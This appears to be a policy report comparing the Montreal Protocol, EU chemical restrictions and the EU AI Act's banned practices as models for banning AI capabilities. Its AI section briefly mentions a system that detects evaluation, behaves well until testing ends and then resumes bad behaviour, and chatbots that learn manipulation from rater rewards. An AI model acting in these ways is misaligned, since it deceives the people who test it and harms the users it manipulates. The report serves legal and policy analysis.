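| Substance | Developed countries, as agreed in 1987 | Developed countries, by 1997 | Developing countries, by 1997 |
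|---|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | Half the 1986 level by 1998 | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 |
| Three main halons | Freeze at the 1986 level | Zero from 1994 | Zero from 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride, used to make CFCs | No limit | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | No limit | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2015 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | No limit | Zero from 2005 | Zero from 2015 |

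The pace of the phase-out owed much to a rule that lets the parties speed up the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, though in practice they decide by consensus. The change binds every party six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay compliance for ten years. From 1991, a Multilateral Fund financed by developed countries covered the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Donors budgeted $160 million for the first three years, plus $80 million for the accession of India and China, and $510 million for the next three years. Developed countries could also produce slightly more than their own limits allowed, in order to supply developing countries without encouraging them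 to build new factories.

The parties can exempt uses that they agree are essential. Few exemptions remained after the 1996 deadline, mainly for human health, laboratory work and solid rocket motors. Governments must apply for them, and DeSombre notes that the parties have rejected a number of applications.

### The trade ban in Article 4

Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with non-parties, meaning states not bound by the treaty. For the original eight chemicals, the restrictions work as follows.

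| Item | Rule for trade with non-parties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The chemicals themselves | Ban on imports from 1990 and on exports from 1993 | In force; later amendments set similar bans for other chemicals |
| Products that contain them | Ban on imports of listed products, except by parties that object to the list | The list took effect in May 1992 and covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and ingredients for plastics |
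| Products made with them but containing none | Ban or restriction on imports, if the parties find it feasible | In 1993 the parties decided that it was not |
| Technology for making or using them | Parties must discourage exports as far as practicable | Exception for equipment that recycles, contains, destroys or replaces the chemicals |
| Public finance | No new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them | Same exception |

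A state outside the protocol can avoid the import and export bans if it submits data and a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the controls. The bans therefore apply to states that refuse the limits, whether or not they have signed. A party that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals added by that amendment.

The consumption formula also gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join the Protocol. Since 1993, a country has not been allowed to subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. If 30 of the 50 tonnes exported in the earlier example went to a non-party, the exporting country's consumption would rise from 70 to 100 tonnes.

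The third row of the table shows the limit of what customs officers could do. In the late 1980s manufacturers used CFCs to make goods as different as circuit boards and flash-frozen food. The treaty's technical panel found that traces in some products would be very expensive to detect and that electronics cleaned with CFCs would carry no trace.

### Barrett's explanation of why states joined

The economist Scott Barrett has made the best-known argument that these trade measures were decisive. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty on a shared resource must simultaneously attract broad participation, make participants comply, and require substantial cuts. Trade restrictions can offset leakage by removing the cost advantage of producers outside the treaty, or they can be severe enough to deter states from staying outside.

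In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade ban changed what each government stood to gain by joining. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 equal countries, and trade between any two of them in the goods covered by the ban is worth 1 to each. Giving up CFCs costs a country 20 more than it gains from its own contribution to protecting the ozone layer. Without the trade ban, every country does better by continuing to use CFCs.

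Under a trade ban, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If k other countries have joined, a country keeps trade worth k by joining and 99 − k by staying out. Joining costs 20, so a country does better by joining only if k − 20 is greater than 99 − k, which means at least 60 others must have joined. Once all 100 have joined, none gains by leaving. If a fund pays 10 of the 20, the tipping point falls from 60 to 55.

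The OECD study calls the same effect an "accelerator", because each country that joins shrinks the market left to those outside. It also explains why a successful ban has little visible effect on trade. By 1997 the treaty had 163 parties, and the 24 states outside it had about 120 million people and no significant CFC industry, so there were almost no countries left to penalize.

### How much of the success the trade ban explains

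South Korea fits Barrett's account best. Its factories made 36 percent of the controlled chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient outside the treaty. Early estimates put the cost of switching far above what Korea could expect from the Fund. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened their access to American and European markets. Korea joined in 1992. When it was deciding, nobody knew that the most alarming part of the threat, the possible ban on goods made with CFCs, would never come into force.

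The trade ban in Article 4 explains less well why India and China joined. They had nearly 40 percent of the world's population between them and could expect to sell refrigerators at home for decades, so losing export markets worried them less. Both made it clear that they would join only in return for adequate funding. Few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting of June 1990, although Article 4 had been in the text since 1987. Membership rose quickly after the meeting agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. The OECD concludes that the Fund brought in India and China, and that the trade ban then made joining the better choice for practically everyone else. It also warns that nobody can separate the effects of the two measures.

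The United States and most other large producers joined without the threat of exclusion from trade, since they signed before there was a bloc that could exclude them. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 had alarmed their voters, and the health benefits were large. EPA estimated that uncontrolled CFC use would cause about 154 million extra cases of non-melanoma skin cancer in the United States by 2075, and that halving CFC production and imposing a freeze on halons would reduce that to 3.7 million. Rabe (2026) stresses divisions within the chemical industry, where some firms, including major American ones, already held patents on the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in faster global adoption.

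The trade ban also does not explain why countries cut so deeply. By 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons had fallen 88 percent from its 1986 level in the European Union and 85 percent in Japan, and the United States was using up old stocks. Substitutes had arrived sooner and more cheaply than the industry had predicted. DuPont had stopped looking for new ones around 1980 and resumed in 1986, once regulation looked likely, so the treaty helped create the substitutes that made compliance affordable. Domestic taxes also helped, and by 1995 the American tax on CFC-11 was $5.35 a pound, which made many substitutes cheaper.

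Later evidence suggests that trade links have some effect even without the threat of exclusion. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, studied regional trade agreements, some of which have clauses requiring members to control ozone-depleting chemicals. Countries in agreements with these clauses ratified the treaty's amendments faster. New trade agreements without the clauses led countries to use more of the chemicals, though still within their limits, and the clauses offset much or all of that increase. The effect did not depend on whether a country could enforce the clause through the agreement's dispute procedure, so fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation.

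Barrett's argument therefore helps explain why so many countries joined the treaty, particularly exporting countries that were neither rich nor very large. It is weaker at explaining the decisions of the first members and of the two largest developing countries, and it hardly explains the speed of the phase-out.

Article 4 also has no force against a member that cheats. The treaty relies instead on a ten-member Implementation Committee, which can question a government, publicise its failure and make recommendations to the other parties. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that these measures worked where compliance was easy. The committee questioned 16 countries that had persistently failed to report data, and only four did not cooperate. A threat to cut off Mauritania's funding got results almost at once. Where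 compliance was more expensive, countries needed financial help. When Russia, Ukraine and Belarus could not meet the 1996 deadline, the committee's approval of their plans became a condition for international aid. The other parties could withhold the benefits of membership, but they mostly used those benefits to reward a return to compliance.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

The phase-out in rich countries created a black market that its designers had not foreseen. Estimates from 1997 put illegal trade at about 20,000 tonnes a year, roughly 5 percent of what the United States had consumed in 1986. Industry sources thought that smugglers might have supplied up to a fifth of the CFCs then in use. In some American ports, CFCs were the most valuable contraband after narcotics.

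Most of the demand for smuggled CFCs came from car owners. About 90 percent of American cars had air conditioning, and converting an old unit to a new coolant cost between $200 and $800. A garage that refilled old units with smuggled gas could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister. The tax on CFCs encouraged honest companies to switch, but it also made smuggling more profitable, so each tax increase raised the expected penalty needed to deter smugglers.

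CFCs were plentiful because the treaty let factories in developing countries operate until 2010 and factories in rich countries produce for export to them, and because Russia missed its deadline. Smugglers labelled new gas as recycled, which is hard to disprove, or declared that a shipment was only passing through an American port and then unloaded it there. Customs officers could easily identify the chemical, but not whether the shipment was legal.

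In 1997 the parties agreed to require import and export licences but rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system. DeSombre expected the problem to shrink by itself, because old air conditioners wear out and large industrial users would not risk putting impure gas into expensive equipment. She also quotes an American government scientist's warning that a cheating rate of only 10 percent could stop CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling.

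### The return of CFC-11

After 2010 no country was supposed to make CFCs except for exempted uses, so any substantial new production was likely to be a violation. Evidence of such a violation came from monitoring stations far from industry. They recorded a steady fall in the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, from 2002 to 2012, but the decline then slowed by about half. CFC-11 breaks down over decades at a roughly known rate, so scientists can estimate from the change in concentration how much is still being released.

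In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues calculated that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, after 2012, while governments were reporting almost no production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the north. Changes in atmospheric circulation could have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase.

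Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using wind models and measurements from two stations downwind, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They reported in 2019 that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase coming mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because much of the world has no station close enough to detect regional emissions.

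Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, to around their 2008–2012 average, and emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before the rise. The timing suggests that exposure and Chinese enforcement ended most of the violation. Article 4 could not have helped, since China was a party.

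Outsiders found the violation without access to any factory or help from the government concerned, but the first published evidence of the rise came about five years after it began.

### Illegal trade today

The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier coolants and do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. It requires parties to cut HFCs in stages. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all parties have met their first targets.

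Those figures come from governments and cover legal trade. Everitt (2026) reports in *European HFC phase-out remains on track* that companies in the EU legally sold 2 percent less than the maximum quantity in 2025. That total excludes smuggled gas. Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases*, published in November 2026, describes a thriving illegal market supplied from China through Bulgaria, Serbia and Romania. Reporters found many advertisements for HFCs on Alibaba, Facebook Marketplace and Made-in-China, and sellers who would ship to Europe without asking for the necessary documents. Older coolants are also still sold illegally. For *Cold play*, Ngwenya (2026) bought a cylinder of R22, an ozone-depleting gas, for cash from an unregistered dealer in Durban.

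At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029. They failed to agree on better licensing and other measures against illegal trade, even voluntary ones. They also failed to agree on terms for new air-monitoring stations in regions that have few, mainly in the global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports an unexplained gap between the emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, that countries report and what scientists measure in the air. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged voluntary data sharing.

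### Which of these advantages AI has

DeSombre calls the Montreal Protocol "remarkably particular" because it dealt with a specific group of man-made chemicals with fairly limited uses. A ban on an AI capability would have only some of the treaty's advantages.

AI most resembles CFCs in having few major producers. DuPont alone made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a small number of companies build the most advanced AI models. But buyers of smuggled CFCs use them up and need more, so closing the factories eventually ends the trade, whereas people can keep using and copying an open-weight model even after its developer stops making such models.

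An AI ban's greatest disadvantage compared with the CFC phase-out is that capabilities are harder to measure. CFC-11 is the same molecule whoever makes it, and any country can detect escaped gas by sampling the air. By contrast, regulators have to test for an AI capability, the result may depend on how hard they try, and they can't test a model they don't know exists. A trade ban modelled on Article 4 would also face the problem that the parties could not solve in 1993. Software written with a forbidden AI system may contain no trace of it, just as a circuit board cleaned with CFCs contained no CFCs. Negotiators of an AI treaty could still restrict chips or access to online services, but those are proxies for the capability.

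The prospects for substitutes differ by capability. Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it, so refrigerator makers lost few sales to the ban on CFCs once another coolant worked. An image editor that refuses to undress people can likewise keep most of its customers. A ban on AI systems that break into computer networks would cause a larger absolute loss, because no harmless product can replace them.

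## EU chemical law: imported goods and substitute substances

The European Union faces a problem similar to the one the Montreal Protocol addressed with trade measures against non-parties. If it stops European factories from using a chemical, foreign factories can still put the chemical in their goods and sell them to Europeans. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law since 2007, regulators can ban a substance in two ways: through authorisation, which does not cover imported goods containing the substance, or through restriction, which can.

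### How the two bans work

Under authorisation, the EU lists a dangerous substance and sets a "sunset date". After that date, no company may use the substance in the EU, or supply it for use there, without a permit for that use. Mixing a listed plasticiser into vinyl flooring counts as a use, so a European flooring factory needs a permit, but a shop that imports the finished flooring doesn't need one, however much of the plasticiser the flooring contains.

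A restriction can apply to the flooring itself. Article 67 of REACH, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), covers a substance on its own, in a mixture or in an "article", the law's term for a finished object. REACH counts importing as placing goods on the market, so a restriction on placing goods on the market binds both importers and domestic manufacturers.

The burden of proof also differs. The EU can list a substance for authorisation because of its hazardous properties alone, and each company must then justify its own use. To restrict a substance, the authorities must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The EU can therefore more easily burden its own factories through authorisation than stop imports through restriction.

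The burden on those factories is lighter than the word "ban" suggests. According to ClientEarth, an environmental law group, a company that applies for a permit before a set deadline may carry on as before until the European Commission decides. Companies had met the deadline in more than 90 percent of cases, so for most of them the immediate burden was the application and the uncertainty, not a halt in production.

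Importers of finished goods have some duties even when a substance isn't restricted. If an article contains more than 0.1 percent by weight of a substance on the EU's list of candidates for authorisation, the supplier must tell business customers how to use the article safely and answer a consumer's question within 45 days, according to Compliance & Risks' *REACH Substances Restrictions in Articles* (2023). These duties may embarrass a seller, but they don't bar the product from the EU market.

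### Four plasticisers

Phthalates are oily liquids that manufacturers add to PVC and other plastics to soften them. The EU classifies four of them, DEHP, DBP, BBP and DIBP, as toxic for reproduction. People are exposed to them through food, dust, air and skin contact. All four had a sunset date of 21 February 2015, but the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/2005* (2018) applied a general restriction to articles containing them only from 7 July 2020. For almost five and a half years, the rules for an ordinary consumer product such as vinyl flooring depended on whether it was made inside or outside the EU.

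| Period | Flooring made in the EU with DEHP | Imported flooring that contains DEHP |
|---|---|---|
| Before 21 February 2015 | Legal | Legal |
| 21 February 2015 to 6 July 2020 | Legal only with a permit, or while a timely application was pending | Legal, with duties to inform customers |
| From 7 July 2020 | Illegal to place on the EU market at or above the limit | Illegal to place on the EU market at or above the limit |

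The gap was narrower for some products. The EU already banned toys and childcare articles containing DEHP, DBP or BBP, whether imported or made in the EU, and separate laws governed food packaging, medical devices and electrical equipment.

The 2020 limit is 0.1 percent by weight of the plasticised material, for the four phthalates added together. A material with 0.06 percent DEHP and 0.05 percent DBP therefore fails, although each substance alone would pass. The limit applies to each plasticised material in a product, so the weight of the other parts doesn't count. If a one-kilogram bag has a 50-gram handle containing half a gram of DEHP, the bag is illegal because DEHP makes up 1 percent of the handle, even though it is 0.05 percent of the whole bag. Plasticisers soften plastic only at concentrations much higher than the limit, so manufacturers can't comply by using slightly less.

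Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers got extra time, until January 2024, and an indefinite exemption for certain spare parts. The restriction also exempts goods used only outdoors, in industry or on farms, if the soft plastic does not touch mucous membranes or have prolonged contact with skin, defined as more than 10 minutes continuously or 30 minutes a day with interruptions. Food-contact materials were also excluded, and Food Packaging Forum reported that civil society groups wanted the same protection for them.

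The restriction equalised conditions only for goods sold in the EU. A European factory that used DEHP in goods for export still needed a permit, while its competitors abroad did not.

### The duty to examine imported goods

REACH addresses this gap in Article 69(2). After a substance's sunset date, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) must consider whether the substance's use in articles poses a risk that is not adequately controlled. If ECHA finds such a risk, it must prepare a restriction proposal. ECHA's procedure allows 12 months to submit the proposal after giving notice of it, but Article 69(2) sets no deadline for the initial examination.

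The delay over phthalates began before the sunset date. Denmark proposed a restriction in 2011, but the Commission declined to adopt it because the data did not then show that combined exposure was a risk. ECHA and Denmark tried again in April 2016 with new evidence, including measurements of phthalates in urine samples from across the EU. ECHA's two scientific committees supported the proposal in 2017. The Commission adopted the restriction in December 2018 and gave companies 18 months to comply, half the period the socio-economic committee had considered reasonable.

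The Commission's stated reasons concern exposure and health. They include no estimate of European manufacturers' losses to importers. Competition alone would not have justified the restriction, because risk is the only test under Article 69(2). The restriction held domestic and foreign producers to the same minimum standard as a by-product of protecting consumers.

Limits on substances in finished goods don't address dangers that exist only in the factory. Chrome platers, for example, use chromium trioxide, which causes cancer in workers. REACH requires a permit for it, but the finished coating is metallic chromium and contains no chromium trioxide, so a limit on the substance in articles would not affect imported chrome taps. Companies applying for permits have often told ECHA that they would move production outside the EU if it refused them. It is in their interest to predict this, but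 the permit requirement does give them a reason to move. If they did, the risk would shift from European workers to workers elsewhere.

### What inspectors find

A restriction on imports helps domestic manufacturers only if someone checks the goods. National authorities carry out the checks, and ECHA's Enforcement Forum coordinates their joint projects. In a project published in 2018, inspectors in 27 countries checked more than 5,600 products and found that 18 percent broke a REACH restriction. One in five of the toys they tested for phthalates contained more than the permitted amount, years after the EU had banned those phthalates in toys.

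A project published in 2023 covered more than 2,400 products in 26 countries, mostly consumer goods, and again 18 percent broke EU chemical law. The rate was 52 percent for electrical devices such as chargers and headphones, 18 percent for sports equipment and 16 percent for non-electric toys. Phthalates in soft plastic were among the most common violations. The results were worse for goods sold online. In a 2021 project, inspectors in 29 countries examined nearly 6,000 products on websites and marketplaces, and more than three quarters of those they checked against the restrictions failed.

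Inspectors look for products they already suspect, so these figures do not measure the share of all goods on sale that are illegal. The projects also differed in what they checked, so an online failure rate four times as high does not mean that online goods are four times as dangerous. The results do show that prohibited goods remain easy to find. A seller abroad who posts parcels directly to customers may also have no office or assets in the EU, so the authorities can do little beyond removing the listing. The expected penalty is then close to zero, and European manufacturers that obey the restriction must still compete with sellers who ignore it.

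A third of EU member states carried out no targeted checks for PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), which surveyed all 27. PFAS are a large group of very durable chemicals that the EU has so far restricted only in part.

### Replacing one bisphenol with another

Even perfect inspection would not help if manufacturers could replace a banned substance with a related one that does similar harm. Regulators call this regrettable substitution, and the usual example is bisphenol A (BPA). For decades, shops printed receipts on thermal paper containing BPA, which reacts with a dye when heated. Since January 2020, a REACH restriction has banned thermal paper containing 0.02 percent or more of BPA, because it can pass through the skin of pregnant cashiers and harm their unborn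 children.

Paper manufacturers could switch to bisphenol S (BPS), which does the same job. Both molecules have two rings, each with a hydroxyl group, joined by a bridge that contains a carbon atom in BPA and a sulphur atom in BPS. A receipt printed on BPS paper complies with the restriction because BPS is a different substance.

The resemblance matters because BPA can imitate the hormone oestrogen. In a systematic review of 32 studies, Rochester and Bolden (2015) found that BPS and another substitute, bisphenol F, act on hormones in similar ways to BPA, with potencies of the same order of magnitude. Most of the studies used cells and the rest used animals, so the review is good evidence of a shared mechanism but does not measure illness in people. In January 2023, three years after its restriction on BPA in receipts took effect, the EU added BPS to the list of candidates for authorisation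 because it considered BPS toxic for reproduction and disruptive to hormones. Candidate status does not ban a substance, but it requires suppliers to inform customers about it.

A narrow ban can leave a less hazardous substitute available. When the EU restricted the four phthalates, many manufacturers had already turned to DINP, which is also a phthalate. ECHA's risk committee concluded in 2018 that the evidence did not justify classifying DINP as toxic for reproduction. A ban on every phthalate would have removed a substitute that the committee considered less hazardous. Legislators can also ban a likely substitute in advance. The Commission extended the toy ban to DIBP partly because it could replace DBP.

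### The proposal to ban PFAS as a class

PFAS are too numerous to restrict one at a time. They repel water, grease and dirt and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in raincoats, pans, firefighting foam, medical devices and semiconductors. According to the Court of Auditors, about 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400. The EU takes five years on average to restrict one, and manufacturers often replace it with another PFAS. Even if regulators could handle 100 at a time, they would need 70 years to get through 1,400.

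Each restriction adopted so far covers specific PFAS and leaves out the rest of the family. After regulators acted against PFOA, which has a chain of eight carbon atoms, many textile makers switched to chemicals based on six. The EU restricted the main six-carbon acid, PFHxA, in 2024. Another law, described in Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026), lists the related acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms as persistent organic pollutants.

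In 2023 five countries, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway, proposed to restrict PFAS as a whole class, defined by chemical structure. A substance is a PFAS if at least one of its carbon atoms has three fluorine atoms attached, or two if the carbon is in the middle of a chain, and has no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached. A few subgroups that break down fully are exempt. The coolant HFC-134a is therefore a PFAS, while HFC-32 is not, because its only carbon atom also carries hydrogen. A chemist can apply this test to a molecule that nobody has made yet, and a manufacturer can't avoid it by changing the length of the chain.

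The definition covers about 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. Critics say these chemicals have too little in common. The OECD, which published the definition in 2021, warned that it describes a substance's structure, not whether the substance is harmful. Makers of fluoropolymers, the plastics used in non-stick pans and industrial seals, argue that their molecules are too large to enter living cells. Supporters of the ban reply that factories release smaller PFAS when making these plastics and that the waste lasts for generations.

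Part of the disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of missing data. The Court of Auditors found that companies had not supplied enough data to assess the hazards of most PFAS, although REACH is supposed to keep substances without data off the market. If regulators must prove harm one molecule at a time, missing data protects the manufacturer. A class ban removes that protection but may prohibit some harmless substances. ECHA's risk committee accepted the case for restricting PFAS as a class in March 2026. White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* reports that the committee acknowledged the data were limited but reasoned that PFAS already released stay in the environment, so the risk grows for as long as people use them.

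Inspectors also need a test they can afford. No laboratory can look for 14,000 substances, so the 2023 proposal set limits for the PFAS that laboratories can identify, as low as 25 parts per billion for a single substance, and added a measurement of total fluorine. If a product contained more than 50 parts per million of fluorine, the supplier would have to show the authorities whether it came from PFAS. Total fluorine is only a proxy for PFAS, but this rule would make the supplier, who knows the product's ingredients, responsible for the proof. ECHA's committees were still examining concentration limits and enforceability in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Highlights December RAC and SEAC meetings*.

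### Exemptions and delay

A definition this broad inevitably covers products that people want to keep. The five countries proposed numerous derogations, or exemptions for particular uses, many of them time-limited. A consultation in 2023 drew more than 5,600 comments, and the five countries later added an option that would let some uses continue if companies controlled their emissions.

Considering risk alone, ECHA's risk committee then favoured a full ban on making, selling and using PFAS, while its socio-economic committee, which weighs costs and alternatives, preferred a ban with targeted derogations. If the EU grants derogations, the risk committee wants them accompanied by labels, disposal instructions and other controls, as ECHA (2026) told other European agencies in June. Environmental groups accept some exemptions but want them to be few and strictly time-limited, according to EEB's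 *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026).

Eight sectors that the five countries added during the process did not get a detailed assessment. According to the National Law Review, ECHA said that evaluating them would take significant time beyond 2026. The proposal still covers them, so the Commission must decide on exemptions with less evidence than it has for the original 14 sectors.

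The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. REACH gives that committee twelve months for an opinion. The Commission must next make a legislative proposal, expected in early 2027 according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), and the member states must then vote on it. In early December 2026 the class ban therefore remained a proposal, with no binding list of exemptions.

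Meanwhile, the wait has held up narrower rules. The Court of Auditors notes that the EU has begun no new procedure to restrict individual PFAS since the five countries made their proposal, and that some member states have gone ahead with stricter national rules. France, for example, has banned PFAS in cosmetics, most clothing and ski wax since January 2026. A manufacturer may now face different rules in neighbouring countries, which a common floor is supposed to prevent. In its draft opinion, the socio-economic committee called for EU-wide action to avoid trade distortions and keep a level playing field, according to Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *ECHA committees support PFAS restriction*.

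Derogations can also put companies that invest in substitutes at a disadvantage. Suppose one company has spent money on a PFAS-free seal for pumps and its rival has not. Under a full ban, the first company wins the rival's customers. If the EU exempts pump seals for twelve years because alternatives are scarce, the rival keeps its customers and the investment earns little. Companies that expect an exemption have less reason to look for a substitute, and those that have found one have a reason to lobby against the exemption. A fixed end date reduces the problem only if companies believe the EU will keep to it.

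The EU has tried a compromise for bisphenols in food packaging. A regulation that took effect in January 2025 bans BPA there, and any other bisphenol that the EU has formally classified as a serious hazard of certain kinds, such as a hormone disruptor, unless a company obtains specific approval. Manufacturers can't simply switch to BPS, and bisphenols without such a classification stay outside the automatic ban. But a little-studied substitute can stay on sale until someone has done the research and the EU has classified it. Anyone drafting a ban on an AI capability will have to choose between the same risks, without a molecular structure to define the class.

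## The first eight practices banned by the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, defines what it forbids by describing practices. Article 5 has prohibited eight of them since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) set out how the Commission reads each one, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. In one line each, Article 5 bans AI systems that:

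- manipulate or deceive people in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to;
- exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same risk of significant harm;
- score people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
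- build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sort people by their biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation;
- identify people remotely and in real time in public places for the police, except in searches for certain victims and suspects or to prevent grave threats.

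Seven of the bans cover both supplying a system and using it. The eighth, on live facial recognition, covers only use, so a company may still sell the technology. The Act exempts purely military and national security systems. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so a developer may build and study a manipulative system in its laboratory. The bans, set out in Article 5, apply to open-source systems too. Because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

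The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the Act forbids practices and leaves the technology legal. Three of the bans show how much the legality of a use depends on its purpose, setting or effect.

### Manipulation that causes significant harm

The ban on manipulation applies only when four conditions are all met. Someone must supply or use the system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the purpose or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

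The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. A chatbot can learn manipulative habits from its training data, or because the people rating its answers rewarded them. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that urges users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider could expect some users to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, it has broken the law even though it meant to make them healthier. The Commission says the ban may also cover a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the test ends and then resumes its bad behaviour, if serious harm is likely.

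The harm condition leaves much persuasion legal. An AI companion may imitate human feeling to keep its users engaged if it is unlikely to cause unhealthy dependence or other serious harm. A therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a music service may infer its listeners' moods to choose songs.

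The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission suggests that authorities judge each case by how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Suicide qualifies and bruises don't, but a companion app that leaves many of its users somewhat lonelier is much harder to classify. The Commission concedes that psychological harm accumulates slowly and is difficult to measure. Authorities would normally ask how a technique affects an average member of the group it targets, but they may consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalized.

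A company under investigation could therefore dispute the technique, its effect, the seriousness of the harm and whether the company could have foreseen it. This weakens the ban as a common minimum standard, because a companion app that stays well within the rules can lose users to one that operates close to the limit.

For general-purpose chatbots, the ban on harmful manipulation comes close to regulating the product itself. Providers may still sell very persuasive chatbots, but the Commission expects them not to release systems that are reasonably likely to manipulate people harmfully, and to build in whatever safeguards are feasible and proportionate. Terms of use alone can't meet that duty, because the danger comes from the chatbot's behavior as well as from what customers do with it.

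### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Whether the Act bans emotion recognition depends mainly on where people use it. Lawmakers doubted that the technology works reliably, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. They worried most about workers and students, who are in a weak position to object. The same software can still be sold for use outside workplaces and schools.

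| Article 5 bans | Article 5 allows |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracking its employees' anger | The same call centre tracking its customers' anger |
| A school requiring students to use a language app that reads their emotions | Someone using the same app outside any school |
| An employer inferring from a frown that a worker is unhappy | A broadcaster counting how often its presenters smile |
| Software inferring an employee's mood from typing rhythm | Software inferring mood from the words of a text |
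| An employer measuring staff boredom | An employer measuring it where a lapse in concentration around dangerous machines could injure someone |

In the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, "emotions" includes intentions but not physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that warns a tired lorry driver is legal. "Workplace" covers job applicants, contractors, volunteers and people on video calls. The medical exception is narrow. The Commission would not let an employer screen staff for burnout or depression, but would allow a system that helps an autistic employee. Call centres may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results are not shared with human resources and do not affect anyone's job.

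The row on typing and text rests on the Commission's interpretation. Article 5 mentions only inferring emotions, but the Act elsewhere defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving, and the Commission applies that definition here too. Under this reading, an employer that may no longer analyse its workers' voices for emotion may still analyse the wording of their emails, subject to data-protection and employment law. As with the switch from bisphenol A to bisphenol S, the employer can keep monitoring workers' feelings by a method the ban does not cover.

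A provider of a general-purpose system often can't know where its customers will use it. The Commission says such a provider may exclude banned uses in its contract and explain the rules in its instructions, and should act if it learns that a customer is breaking them. The provider does not have to remove the capability. The European employers and schools that use the system carry most of the burden of complying.

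The Act classifies emotion recognition outside work and education as "high-risk", which brings duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Lawmakers have postponed those duties until December 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Since August 2026, however, organisations using these systems have had to inform the people exposed to them.

### Untargeted scraping of faces

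Facial recognition compares a new photograph with a database of stored faces. Article 5 bans AI systems that create or expand these databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Scraping means collecting data automatically, and the Commission compares the untargeted kind to a vacuum cleaner that takes in everything it can. The ban applies even if people posted the pictures themselves, or if the scraper respected websites' requests to leave some pages alone.

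A police force may still search the web for images of one suspect or of a group of trafficking victims, because that search is targeted. The Commission closes one obvious loophole here: a company can't scrape one group after another until it has effectively collected everybody. But several neighbouring activities remain outside the ban:

- scraping other biometric data, such as voice samples;
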